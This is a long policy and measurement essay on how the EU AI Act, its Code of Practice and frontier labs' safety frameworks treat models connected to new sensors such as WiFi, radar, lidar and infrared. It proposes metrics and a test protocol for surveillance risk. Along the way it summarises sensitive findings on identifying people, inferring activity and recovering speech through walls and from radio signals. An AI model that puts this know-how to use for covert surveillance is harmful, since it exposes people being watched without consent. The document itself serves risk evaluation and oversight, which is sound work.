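The European Union has rules for general-purpose AI models and separate rules for the systems people build with them. The model rules come closest to requiring tests with new sensors. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice must test their most advanced models with the tools and connections they expect people to use, but only for risks they classify as systemic. A developer could reasonably decide that spying on people through WiFi is not one of those risks. The system rules cover identifying people by their gait, whatever sensor records it, but many of them won't apply until December 2027.

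### The Code of Practice

The AI Act, an EU law from 2024, places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta.

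Signing the Code also gives a company less legal protection than following an official technical standard would. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that regulators presume compliance only when a company follows such a standard, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, and gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. A model's use of tools can also determine its classification, according to the European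 Commission's FAQ.

The chapter therefore doesn't cover Whisper, the BFId network or OmniGait, which are small specialised models. It could cover a frontier model used to build or operate a similar system.

### A sensor as a source of risk

The chapter lists model features that could give rise to systemic risk. Three of the capabilities on the list are relevant to sensors: processing several kinds of input (such as "text, images, audio, video, and further modalities"), using tools (including hardware that is not part of the model), and controlling physical systems.

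A separate list covers affordances and other sources of risk, including access to tools, computing power and physical systems, how a developer distributes a model, and how many people use it. In the Wi-Chat experiment, GPT-4o's skill at reading a plot was a capability, while its access to WiFi readings was an affordance. Connecting a model to a receiver changes its affordances even if nobody retrains it.

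However, these are only factors for a developer to consider when it looks for risks. The words "further modalities" do not require anyone to test a model on radar, WiFi or infrared data.

### Must a developer test its chatbot on WiFi data?

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a chatbot in the EU. Whether it must test the chatbot's ability to spy on people through WiFi depends first on whether such spying is a systemic risk.

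Every signatory must assess four risks: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. WiFi surveillance does not fit well under any of them. An eavesdropper who recovered keystrokes from a WiFi signal might steal a password, but the chapter describes the cyber risk as attacks that are both large and sophisticated.

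Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the chapter's examples for them to draw on include privacy and the protection of personal data. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses and people that use the model.

WiFi surveillance might well count as having a significant impact, since the Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights. It is harder to argue that the risk is specific to advanced models, because Todt and colleagues identified people with a small network they trained themselves, and software without any neural network can detect breathing. The company could say that the danger comes from the WiFi signal and would exist without its chatbot.

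That argument is weaker for the work a frontier model might do around the sensor, such as writing the software for somebody who can't program, or comparing a log of anonymous WiFi matches with other records to work out who "person 87" is. Both tasks may require an advanced model, and people could easily copy the program. But as far as anyone has shown, the program would still need new recordings in many of the places people wanted to use it, which limits how fast the harm could spread.

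On current evidence, the company could reasonably decide that the risk is not systemic, largely because nobody has measured how much a frontier model adds to WiFi surveillance. A regulator might reply that missing data is a weak justification. Under the chapter's precautionary principle, companies should consider trends in research and adoption when they look for risks.

Either way, before release the company must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe how the company looked for risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and what it assumed about the systems people would build with the model. If the company had not considered sensors, an official could then ask why.

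### What the test would have to include

If the company did classify WiFi surveillance as a systemic risk, it would have to test the model on WiFi data, not only on text and photographs, because the chapter requires evaluations "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk".

Appendix 3.2 of the chapter, on elicitation, also requires a realistic set-up. Evaluators must match the expected use of the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools. They have to take two kinds of connection into account:

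- those that the company plans or is considering for the model
- those that people currently use with similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model

A company with no plans for WiFi sensing would therefore need to find out what other people are doing with it. Such uses would be easy to find, since the Wi-Chat paper names GPT-4o and RuView has an interface for Claude Code. The chapter suggests looking for them by reviewing the literature and monitoring software repositories and public forums.

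The company would probably fail if it argued that GPT-4o is not similar to its new chatbot. The chapter defines a similar model as one with materially similar capabilities, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4o. But companies are supposed to interpret the chapter's terms in light of its purpose, and a literal reading would let a company ignore a use because its new model was better at it, which makes little sense in a safety rule.

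It might argue more convincingly that a research experiment is not a connection people "currently use". Wi-Chat used recordings the researchers had already made, and doesn't show that anyone monitors a home this way. RuView is meant for everyday use, but its pose software did not work as advertised, and its tools for AI agents mainly report presence, breathing and heart rate. At most, RuView would be a reason to test what a model can do with those readings.

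The company would also struggle to rule out such a use, because a chatbot that accepts text and pictures will accept WiFi readings in either form. The company could forbid the use in its terms and check its logs for it, but these measures would mostly help it detect the use after it had started.

Regardless of what people are already doing, Appendix 3.2 also requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing. If the attacker is a stalker with a set of RuView's boards and a coding agent, evaluators should let the model write code, download labelled recordings and train a classifier. Konak's test on motion data would fall well short because it allowed no tools. For an open model, evaluators should also consider fine-tuning, as the Penn State team did with Whisper.

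New sensors can also matter for the four risks that every signatory must assess. A model given live video of a novice's laboratory work might correct mistakes that the novice would not think to describe in writing. A company assessing the risk of biological weapons would then have a reason to test the model with live video, even if it had never considered surveillance.

### When a new connection requires a new test

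The chapter distinguishes quick tests from a full assessment. Companies run the quick tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. The Future of Life Institute copy of the text lists time, training compute, user access and affordances as examples of what a trigger point can depend on. A company could therefore run a quick test whenever it connects a model to a new kind of device, but it could also choose a different trigger. The quick tests need not follow Appendix 3.2, so they might not include the tools or hardware that people would use.

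A company must complete the full assessment, which is more demanding, before it releases a model, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's systemic risks. Examples in Measure 7.6 include access to additional tools and a material change in how people integrate the model into other systems.

| What happens | What the company must do |
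|---|---|
| It reaches a trigger point it has set | Run a quick test |
| It adds an input or tool that undermines its safety case | Complete a full assessment before releasing the change |
| Somebody else makes a connection that undermines its safety case | Complete a full assessment within a reasonable time of finding out |
| Six months pass, for its most capable models | Update its report, with some exceptions |

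OpenAI had no chance to test Wi-Chat in advance, because the researchers made the connection themselves. In such cases, the Code allows the assessment to come after the new use has begun. This is probably unavoidable, because a company can't test every device that somebody might attach to its model.

A bigger weakness is that a new connection triggers a new full assessment only if it undermines the case for accepting a systemic risk. If the company never classified surveillance as a systemic risk, connecting a radar that is useful only for surveillance would not trigger one. The company would need evidence to classify the risk as systemic, but it is required to run the tests that could provide that evidence only after classifying it. The chapter requires open-ended testing for unexpected abilities, but only as part of analysing risks the company has already identified.

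If a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, the company must report it to the AI Office within 15 days of learning of that involvement. The company must also consider past incidents when it looks for systemic risks. A serious case of WiFi stalking with a chatbot's help could therefore lead to tests, but only after someone had been harmed.

The Code also lets companies do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. For instance, they can skip independent outside testing. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and have no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. That last condition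 ought to make the company consider a new radar connection, which the other two might not cover because they don't mention affordances.

### Rules for systems that identify people

The AI Act's rules for systems depend mainly on a system's intended purpose, so they can apply to a small specialised model that the Code leaves out. They are also much more specific than the Code about identifying people.

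The Act defines biometric identification as automatically recognising features of a person's body or behaviour and comparing them with a database to establish who the person is. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 15* page reproduces the Act's examples of these features, which include gait, posture, body shape, heart rate and odour. The definition doesn't depend on the sensor, so it covers gait identification by lidar as well as by camera. It also applies whether or not the person has consented.

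This definition would cover a shopping centre that searched its lidar recordings for a particular customer's walk, which the MMGait experiments suggest is possible. It would probably also cover BFId, although BFId stores what it has learned about people's walks in a neural network instead of a separate list. The European Commission accepts, in its examples of biometric systems, that a reference database can be a transformation of the original biometric records.

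The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, one of which is police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except in limited circumstances. Todt and colleagues give the example of a government using WiFi to recognise people on their way to a protest. The ban would normally cover this if it were done live. If the police searched the recordings later, the system would be classed as high-risk, which is legal but carries many duties.

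Identification is "remote" if people take no active part in it. A hidden WiFi receiver that identifies people as they walk past would count, but a scanner they walk up to at a stadium gate doesn't. Unlike the police ban, the high-risk category also applies on private property, so it could cover a system that recognises visitors to a house.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep logs, check the quality of its data and arrange for human oversight before selling it. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 54*, the Act includes remote identification among high-risk systems because inaccurate systems can produce biased results, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. BFId's volunteers were mostly students, so it would need much more varied data to meet that concern.

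These rules mostly leave out systems that detect people without identifying them. For example, the Commission says thermal cameras that count train passengers or spot trespassers on railway tracks are not high-risk, because they only detect that somebody is there and don't rely on biometric data. The same reasoning would probably apply to a WiFi system that detects whether a house is empty. Presence and breathing are among the easiest things to detect with WiFi, so some of the uses most likely to work are the ones the biometric rules cover least. Other laws, such as those on privacy and stalking, may still apply.

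Another of the Commission's examples is software that police use to follow a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by clothing colour and body outline. The Commission describes this software as not based on biometric data, but the first MMGait study found that outlines alone are nearly always enough to identify somebody who has not changed clothes. A small change to the software could turn a tracking system into an identification system with the same cameras.

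The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it treats as high-risk and bans in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Commission, a police body camera that uses gait and posture to judge whether somebody is about to become violent counts as emotion recognition. An employer who used radar to judge employees' moods from their breathing would probably break the workplace ban.

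The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a model that picks out tanks in radar images for an army. It also places no duties on people who use a system for purely personal reasons, such as a man who spies on his neighbours with WiFi, though he may be breaking other laws.

### Which duties apply now

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. The new dates are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

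| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on real-time biometric identification by police in public places | February 2025 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 | August 2027 |
| High-risk rules for remote biometric identification | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
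| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

A company releasing a new frontier model today has to assess its systemic risks, but the high-risk requirements do not yet apply to companies selling gait recognition systems. The later date for older models applies to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already on the market in August 2025.

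The regulation also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A shopping centre could therefore install a lidar identification system in November 2027 and keep using it without the new duties. Adding a radar later might count as a significant change, especially if it let the system recognise people it had previously missed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

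### What the companies' own frameworks cover

Each signatory of the Code must have a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, and must review that framework at least once a year. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, describe the safeguards for each level and justify the trigger points for quick tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had frameworks before the Code, and their 2025 versions differed in the harms they tracked.

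OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The company's system card from November 2026 uses the same three areas. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for AI that carries out AI research, and kept cyberattacks under review. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might undermine human control.

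None of the three tracked covert surveillance as a harm in its own right. OpenAI's criteria help explain why, since they require a tracked risk to be capable of causing severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Stalking one person through a wall falls far below that threshold. Even surveillance of a whole city might not reach it, because a loss of privacy is not a physical injury and is hard to express in dollars.

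The companies aim to test models with more than a simple prompt. OpenAI's framework calls for the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that the results approximate what a capable attacker could achieve. Anthropic's 2025 policy took into account the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker might use. Google DeepMind tries to equip its models with scaffolding and other additions that people are likely to build. These policies would give evaluators a reason to connect a sensor if it helped with a tracked harm, such as building a weapon, but not if it only helped someone watch their neighbours.

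The company frameworks also differed in what prompted a new test. Under OpenAI's framework, a significant new feature can require a new assessment if it makes the old one no longer reasonably applicable, and a built-in lidar or WiFi input could qualify. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for one after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Attaching a sensor to an unchanged model would not have met the compute condition, however much capability it added. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic has since replaced that version.

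The Code fills some of the gaps in the three companies' frameworks. OpenAI has to assess harmful manipulation under the Code even though its own framework does not track it, and Anthropic has to consider whether new tools and integrations warrant repeating a full assessment. But the Code leaves each company to decide whether surveillance is a systemic risk, and a company that decides it is not can comply without connecting its model to a radar.

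## What the cases share, and how to measure what a sensor adds

To know whether a radar or a WiFi receiver makes its model more dangerous, a company would have to measure what the sensor adds. The six experiments report many scores but compare them with different things: guessing, a camera, an older program or another sensor. The last column of this table is a judgement based on those comparisons, and some of the researchers might disagree with it.

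| Case | New sensor | How people connected it | Baseline | Result | Main source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Chat | WiFi (CSI) | Plots in a chatbot's prompt | 25% by guessing; 98–100% for trained systems | 90% of activities | Sensor |
| Gemini 2.5 | Infrared satellite bands | Coloured pictures in the prompt | F1 of 0.410 with a colour photograph | 0.534 with infrared and a better prompt | General-purpose model |
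| Wireless-Tap | Radar | Fine-tuning Whisper | 83% on ten set words, with an older recogniser | 59% of words in whole sentences at 50 cm, 2% at 3 m | Specialised model |
| Body pose | WiFi (CSI) | Training on a vision model's labels | AP of 84.7 with a camera | 43.5, or 27.3 in a new layout | Specialised model |
| BFId | WiFi reports (BFI) | Training on labelled walks | 84.3% of 170 people with CSI | 99.5% of 161 people | Sensor |
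| MMGait | Infrared camera | Training the same network on each sensor | 60.7% with a colour camera, changed clothes | 78.8% | Sensor |

Wi-Chat's result came mainly from the sensor, since systems trained on the same signal did better than the chatbot. Gemini reached 0.529 with the better prompt and no infrared, so that result came from the model. The Penn State team went from recognizing ten words to whole sentences with the same radar module, which suggests the improvement came from Whisper. The body-pose figures come from *DensePose From WiFi*. The table leaves out RuView because its pose software does not yet work as advertised.

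Only two of the six cases used general-purpose models, and in both the models performed worse than the best specialised systems. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

Most of the teams also converted the signal into a picture, a sound or data in a similar format, which existing networks handle well. An evaluator could therefore guess how well a model will handle an untried sensor by checking whether its signal can be turned into a readable picture or a recognisable sound. But the guess can be wrong. When Hou and colleagues turned radar points into pictures, the share of people a network recognised in different clothes fell from 3.6% to 1.2%.

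### Sensor gain

Let P(m, s) be the score of model m with sensor s. The sensor gain is:

sensor gain = P(m, new) − P(m, old)

A test of what a sensor adds must use the same model, task and prompt with and without the sensor. Mallya and colleagues found that Gemini scored 66.3% on EuroSat with colour photographs and 69.1% with infrared pictures added, a gain of 2.8 percentage points. In the first MMGait study, by Wang and colleagues, replacing the colour camera with an infrared one raised the score by 18.1 points when people changed clothes but didn't raise it when they wore the same clothes.

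A sensor gain also depends on how good the prompt is. The follow-up to the Google experiment makes this clear, because it tried two prompts with and without infrared. Call Gemini with the original prompt m₁ and with the better prompt m₂. The total improvement, from 0.410 to 0.534, is 0.124, and there are two ways to divide it:

- add the infrared first, then improve the prompt: 0.124 = 0.069 + 0.055
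- improve the prompt first, then add the infrared: 0.124 = 0.119 + 0.005

Both calculations are correct. Infrared accounts for more than half of the improvement in the first and 4% in the second. The prompt and the infrared seem to have fixed many of the same mistakes, so whichever was added first accounts for more of the improvement. An evaluator needs all four scores, but should give the most weight to the gain from infrared with the better prompt, because a determined user will probably find a good prompt eventually.

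The choice of "old" sensor can matter even more. Basak and Gowda argued in their first paper that a microphone beside the radar would not pick up any of the voice from the other end of the call. If so, the old score is zero, and the gain is about 59 points at 50 cm and 2 points at 3 m. The radar would almost certainly score lower than a microphone held against the earpiece. It makes sense to compare the radar with whatever the eavesdropper could otherwise have used in the same place.

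Nobody can calculate Wi-Chat's sensor gain, because the researchers did not film the same scenes. In a well-lit room, a chatbot would probably do at least as well with a camera as it did with WiFi, so the gain would be zero or negative. If a wall blocked the camera's view, the chatbot would have to guess and would score 0.25. The gain would then be 0.65 if the chatbot still scored 0.90 with WiFi through the wall, but somebody would have to test whether it does.

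A strict measure can also hide a useful ability. *DensePose From WiFi* reports a score for finding people that averages over several standards of precision. WiFi scores 43.5 and the camera 84.7, so the sensor gain is 43.5 − 84.7 = −41.2. The paper also reports a looser score, which accepts a detection if the predicted box and the true box share at least half of their combined area. By that standard WiFi scores 87.2 and the camera 94.4, a difference of only 7.2. The looser standard could be enough for a burglar who wants to know which end of the room somebody is in, but not for a system that reads hand gestures.

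### What a general-purpose model adds

The second quantity compares models and keeps the sensor fixed:

added value = P(general-purpose model, s) − P(best specialised model, s)

For Wi-Chat, the best specialised system was E-eyes, with a perfect score, so the added value is 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the comparison with untrained systems, where the chatbot scores about 0.65 higher. Only the first difference compares the chatbot with the system that somebody with some labelled recordings would choose. The chatbot reduced the need for labelled data and expertise, but it did not extend what WiFi could reveal.

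The EuroSat results are similar. Mallya and colleagues say that fine-tuned models reach accuracies in the 90s. If those models used the same bands as Gemini, Gemini's added value is about −21 points or worse. The best earlier system that did not learn from EuroSat's labels scored 63.2%, and Gemini beat it by 5.9 points.

The word "best" in the definition matters because specialised models vary widely. In the larger MMGait study, six networks scored between 1.6% and 33.7% at recognising people from the same kind of stick figures after a change of clothes. A chatbot that scored 20% would beat the worst network by about 18 points and lose to the best by about 14, and a developer could truthfully report either comparison.

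An evaluator should report both the sensor gain and the added value, because each is misleading alone. Suppose WiFi through a wall gave a chatbot a sensor gain of 0.65 but an added value of −0.10, meaning that a program from 2014 could do the same. Somebody who saw only the sensor gain might blame the chatbot's developer for a new way of spying, while somebody who saw only the added value might conclude that there was no problem. With both figures, it is easier to see who could do something about the risk. A large sensor gain with a negative added value is mainly a problem for whoever makes the sensor or leaves its signal unencrypted, while a large positive added value is a problem for the model's developer.

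Neither quantity measures how much work the model saves. One could measure that by training the best specialised system on 5 labelled recordings, then 10, then 20, and noting when it overtakes the chatbot. In Wi-Chat this must have happened somewhere between zero recordings and the 275 in the training set. If it took 20, the chatbot would have saved less than two minutes of recording, but if it took 250, the chatbot would have saved nearly the whole effort. As far as I can tell, nobody has made this comparison at a series of training sizes for a chatbot and a new sensor.

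### Replacing a sensor or adding one

People often add a new sensor and keep the old one. The gain is P(m, old and new) − P(m, old), which can be very different from the gain when the new sensor replaces the old one. Hou and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison. Using only outlines from a colour camera, they recognised 47.0% of people in changed clothes in the large database. The table shows how many percentage points each other input gained or lost against that figure, both when it replaced the outlines and when it was added to them.

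| Other input | Instead of the outlines | Together with the outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared pictures | +7.8 | +23.9 |
| Lidar | +8.6 | +19.7 |
| Depth camera | −4.1 | +19.5 |
| Radar | −45.8 | +13.1 |
| Infrared outlines | −21.5 | +1.2 |

Radar was by far the worst replacement for the colour camera, but it added more than ten times as much as infrared outlines did when used alongside the camera. Infrared outlines repeat much of what the camera already shows, while radar apparently doesn't. Someone who tested each sensor alone and dropped the weak ones would have dropped radar first.

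Part of each gain might come from the combined network's second branch rather than from the extra sensor, but that part can't be large, because adding infrared outlines also added a second branch and gained only 1.2 points. A bigger concern is that adding stick figures, which software had drawn from the same colour video, gained 5.3 points without any new hardware. Before crediting a new sensor, an evaluator should check how much can be gained by processing the existing sensor's data differently.

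A second sensor can also slightly reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues added radar to lidar, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 80.4% for people in changed clothes but fell from 97.0% to 96.3% for people in the same clothes.

### A test that evaluators could run

Nobody seems to have published a complete protocol for testing a general-purpose model with new sensors. The design below is an inference from what went right and wrong in the six cases, supported by outside guidance where a source is named.

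Evaluators should start with sensors that are easy to get and that people have already connected to a model, which today means WiFi receivers, thermal cameras, small radars and lidar. For each sensor, they should test a few questions that a stalker, a burglar or a police force might ask, such as whether anyone is in the room, how many people are there, and which of five people just walked past. They should require as much precision as those users need, which may be much less than research benchmarks require.

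Evaluators should then record the same scenes with an ordinary camera, a microphone and the new sensors. They may not need expensive synchronisation. The infrared camera, lidar and radar in MMGait had no common clock, so Hou and colleagues matched the recordings by person, walking direction and condition. Evaluators could reuse one good set of recordings for every new model if they kept it private, as Andon Labs did with its drone test, so that no developer could train on it.

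Each recording set needs several baselines: a program that always gives the same answer, the model with the old sensor, and the best specialised system. When the prompt contains rules for reading the signal, evaluators should also test a short program that applies those rules, which Wi-Chat did not do. Human performance is another useful reference. When nobody can say in absolute terms what score would be worrying, Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with humans, its earlier versions and similar systems.

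Evaluators would next connect the model, starting with the easiest method, which is to put the readings in the prompt as text or pictures and let the model write code to analyse them. They would prompt the model just as carefully with the old sensor's readings, so that differences in prompt quality don't affect the comparison. They can stop early if the score is already high enough to worry about. If it is low, they should continue, because clean-up and fine-tuning may still improve the result, as they did for SenseVoice on radar audio. They would fine-tune the model on part of the recordings, and finally let it call a specialised model as a tool.

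Results for one model may not hold for another. In the Wi-Chat paper, LLaMA's accuracy varied much more with the prompt than DeepSeek's. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier models in four set-ups. The same instructions raised one model to the top score for helping users check its answers and had no measurable effect on another. The study was about alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend), so it is only an analogy for sensors, but it is a good reason to repeat a sensor test when a new model comes out.

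Evaluators should test systems on rooms and people that appear nowhere in the training data. Random splits made several of the systems in the six cases look better than they were. RuView's model for comparing snapshots of a WiFi signal is an extreme example, since the model page says the data came from "one room, one capture, two nodes". A hundred clips from each of ten homes would be much more informative than a thousand clips from one bedroom, which are evidence only about that bedroom. Evaluators should report the result for the worst home as well as the average.

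The number of recordings also limits how small a gain the test can detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and each comes from n separate scenes, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

EuroSat's scores of 66.3% and 69.1% differ by 2.8 percentage points. With 500 scenes for each sensor, the margin of error on that gain is 5.8 points, about twice the gain itself. Using about 2,100 scenes for each sensor would reduce the margin to 2.8 points. Evaluators usually need fewer scenes if they show the model the same ones through both sensors, because a scene that is hard with one sensor tends to be hard with the other. For misuse, large gains matter more than small ones, so a few hundred scenes may be enough. Singapore AISI similarly advises evaluators with few resources to start with a small sample and expand it later.

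None of this measures how much expertise the model saves people, which requires a test with human users. Evaluators could give novices a set of WiFi boards and ask them to work out when a test flat was occupied, with the consent of everyone in it. One group would have only the internet, a second would also have the model, and a third would have the internet and a free, ready-made specialised program. If the second group did much better than the first, the model helped. If the third group did as well as the second, the program helped just as much. Project Fetch, which gave two teams a robot dog each, had the first two groups but not the third.

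Outsiders can repeat such a test only if developers publish the necessary materials. CNX Software reported in March 2026 that a critic of RuView had found no trained weights, training scripts, dataset or evaluation code in RuView's repository. Without these, outsiders could not have measured the sensor gain or the added value.

### The case for testing combinations

Not everyone agrees that evaluators should test models together with what people attach to them. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of how the model affects its users and connected systems. The forum post *AI as systems, not just models* argues for the second kind because "we deploy systems, not isolated models".

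Vishwarupe and colleagues make the argument more carefully. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is everything built around it and C is the setting. In their example, two clinics use the same model. One relays the model's first answer to a question about drug interactions. The other has the model ask about the patient's allergies and current medicines first. A test of M alone gives the same result for both clinics, so it cannot show which one is safer. A sensor would be part of S, so the same argument applies.

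How much a sensor can add has to be measured by experiment. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it a web browser, and compares them by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C reaches some score with a tool, and a model without the tool would need C′ to reach it, the tool's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. One small model learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, and then beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the tools' compute-equivalent gain on those benchmarks was at least 20. Teaching the small model to use them took about 0.1% of the computing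 power used in its original training.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues could measure improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Many people can therefore add abilities to a model that only a few companies could have trained. The estimates are rough because they took their data from other people's papers instead of running experiments, and the models are now old. None of the techniques involved adding a sensor, although Davidson and colleagues mention connecting a model to laboratory robots that synthesise chemicals as a possible danger.

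Their measure is undefined for some sensors. A model without a calculator can learn to do arithmetic with enough training, so C′ for a calculator is large but finite. But a model that receives only pictures of a blank wall can't learn who is behind it, however much computing power its developer uses, so C′ does not exist for a radar that detects people through the wall. Testing a bigger model on photographs would never reveal that ability, which strengthens the case for testing models with the sensor connected.

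Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) add in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe alone, so testing them separately is not enough.

### Too many combinations

One objection is that nobody could test all the combinations. MMGait has twelve kinds of input from five sensors. These inputs can form 66 pairs and 4,095 combinations in total, not counting different models and prompts. Hou and colleagues point out that training a separate network for each combination quickly becomes impractical.

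The objection rules out testing every combination of sensors, but testing a sample can still be useful. Hou and colleagues kept the camera outlines fixed and added one other input at a time. Those eight tests were enough to show that radar helped. This approach would miss an ability that appears only when three sensors work together, so evaluators would have to accept that risk or test a few randomly chosen larger combinations.

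A developer could also state what it left out and why. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumptions that they have considered the important threats and adequately brought out the model's abilities. For example, a developer might write that it tested thermal pictures and WiFi plots but not radar, because radar alone recognises almost nobody. An outside expert who knew the MMGait results could then point out that radar is much more useful alongside a camera.

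Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" for whatever remains untested, with safeguards that start at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous. This works if additions improve a model by a moderate and roughly predictable amount. I doubt it would work as well for sensors, because their effects vary too much for a single buffer. Infrared added almost nothing to a well-prompted Gemini on satellite images, while a radar might give a model a great deal of information about the next room, where it had none before.

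### Leaving it to the people who deploy the system

Others would leave these tests to deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. A care home that installs a fall monitor knows which sensor it has, what the rooms look like and who lives there, but the model's developer doesn't. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), which supports this view, describes a pilot that paired 17 deployers of generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms in Singapore and eight other places. The foundation found that risk depends heavily on how people use the system, and that connecting a model to existing data and software creates more points where it can fail. So deployers can get whole systems tested, and they are probably the best people to arrange it for ordinary products.

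However, a deployer may not know as much as this assumes. Neumann and Singh observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that typically no single organisation can see all the parts of an AI system, because different companies supply and control them. In their example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database shows that they have been working late, an outside service classifies the message as a mental health crisis, and the system files a formal report. Each part may have passed its own tests, and testing the finished application might reveal the needless report but not which part caused it. Agents make this harder because they can choose their tools while they work, so even the deployer may not know in advance which tools they will use.

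Deployers' tests can replace developers' tests for reliability but not for misuse, because deployers test for their own purposes. The care home will check whether the monitor catches falls and how often it raises false alarms, but it has little reason to check whether staff could use the same camera to find out who is sharing a bed. Someone who uses a system to stalk people is also a deployer, and won't commission tests for misuse.

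### Specialised models may be enough

The best-supported objection is that attackers don't need a general-purpose model. Specialised systems got the best results in all six cases, and BFId identified people with a small network that any competent student could train. On this view, a developer that spent months testing its chatbot with WiFi signals would be testing the wrong system.

I think this is largely right about the highest scores today, but much less convincing about who can reach them. A specialised model usually needs training data from the same kind of sensor, and often from the same room. Mallya and colleagues note that specialised satellite models become hard to maintain when a new generation of satellites adds or changes bands, whereas a general-purpose model may need only a new description in the prompt. In the thermal-camera test, which is not one of these six cases, Gemini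 raised far fewer false alarms than two specialised detectors in a bedroom that was new to all three. The comparison covers only one room, but a result like this would make the added value positive.

The two kinds of model also work together. A beginner whose coding agent runs a specialised model gets that model's full score. The added value may also change with the next model release, because Davidson and colleagues found that techniques for improving models often start to work only when the models are large enough.

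If specialised models are the greater danger, somebody should test them too. The EU's code of practice currently does not cover them, and many come from small university teams with no evaluation staff.

### Who could test what

Who is best placed to run a test depends on which part of the system they control. Developers of general-purpose models can test before release, with refusals removed and with fine-tuning that outsiders can't do on a closed model. They could start with little effort by using other people's recordings. A WiFi plot or thermal picture can be uploaded like any other image, so it would fit into the tests they already run on images. For an open model, developers should also try fine-tuning on deliberately degraded sound and pictures before release, because they can't recall the model afterward.

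Government institutes are better placed than companies to collect the private recordings and to run the same test on several companies' models, since one company has little reason to build a shared test for its competitors. Singapore AISI says system tests from different deployments are still hard to compare. Using the same rooms, people and questions in each test would remove much of that difficulty.

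Makers of sensors, and the committees that write standards such as WiFi, could start with a signal and ask what any model could learn from it. They can also act on the answer in ways a model's developer can't. Todt and colleagues needed only a standard network and recordings of volunteers to show that beamforming reports can be used to identify people. The WiFi committee could have commissioned the same experiment before devices began sending those reports unencrypted, and it could commission a similar one for the next kind of report.

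Deployers and outside testing firms can check the finished system in the building where it will be used, including whether it still works after someone moves the furniture. University researchers will probably remain the first to try unlikely combinations of model and sensor, as they were in most of these cases. They could make their results much more useful to others by also scoring the old sensor and the best specialised model on the same recordings, which would usually take a few extra days.
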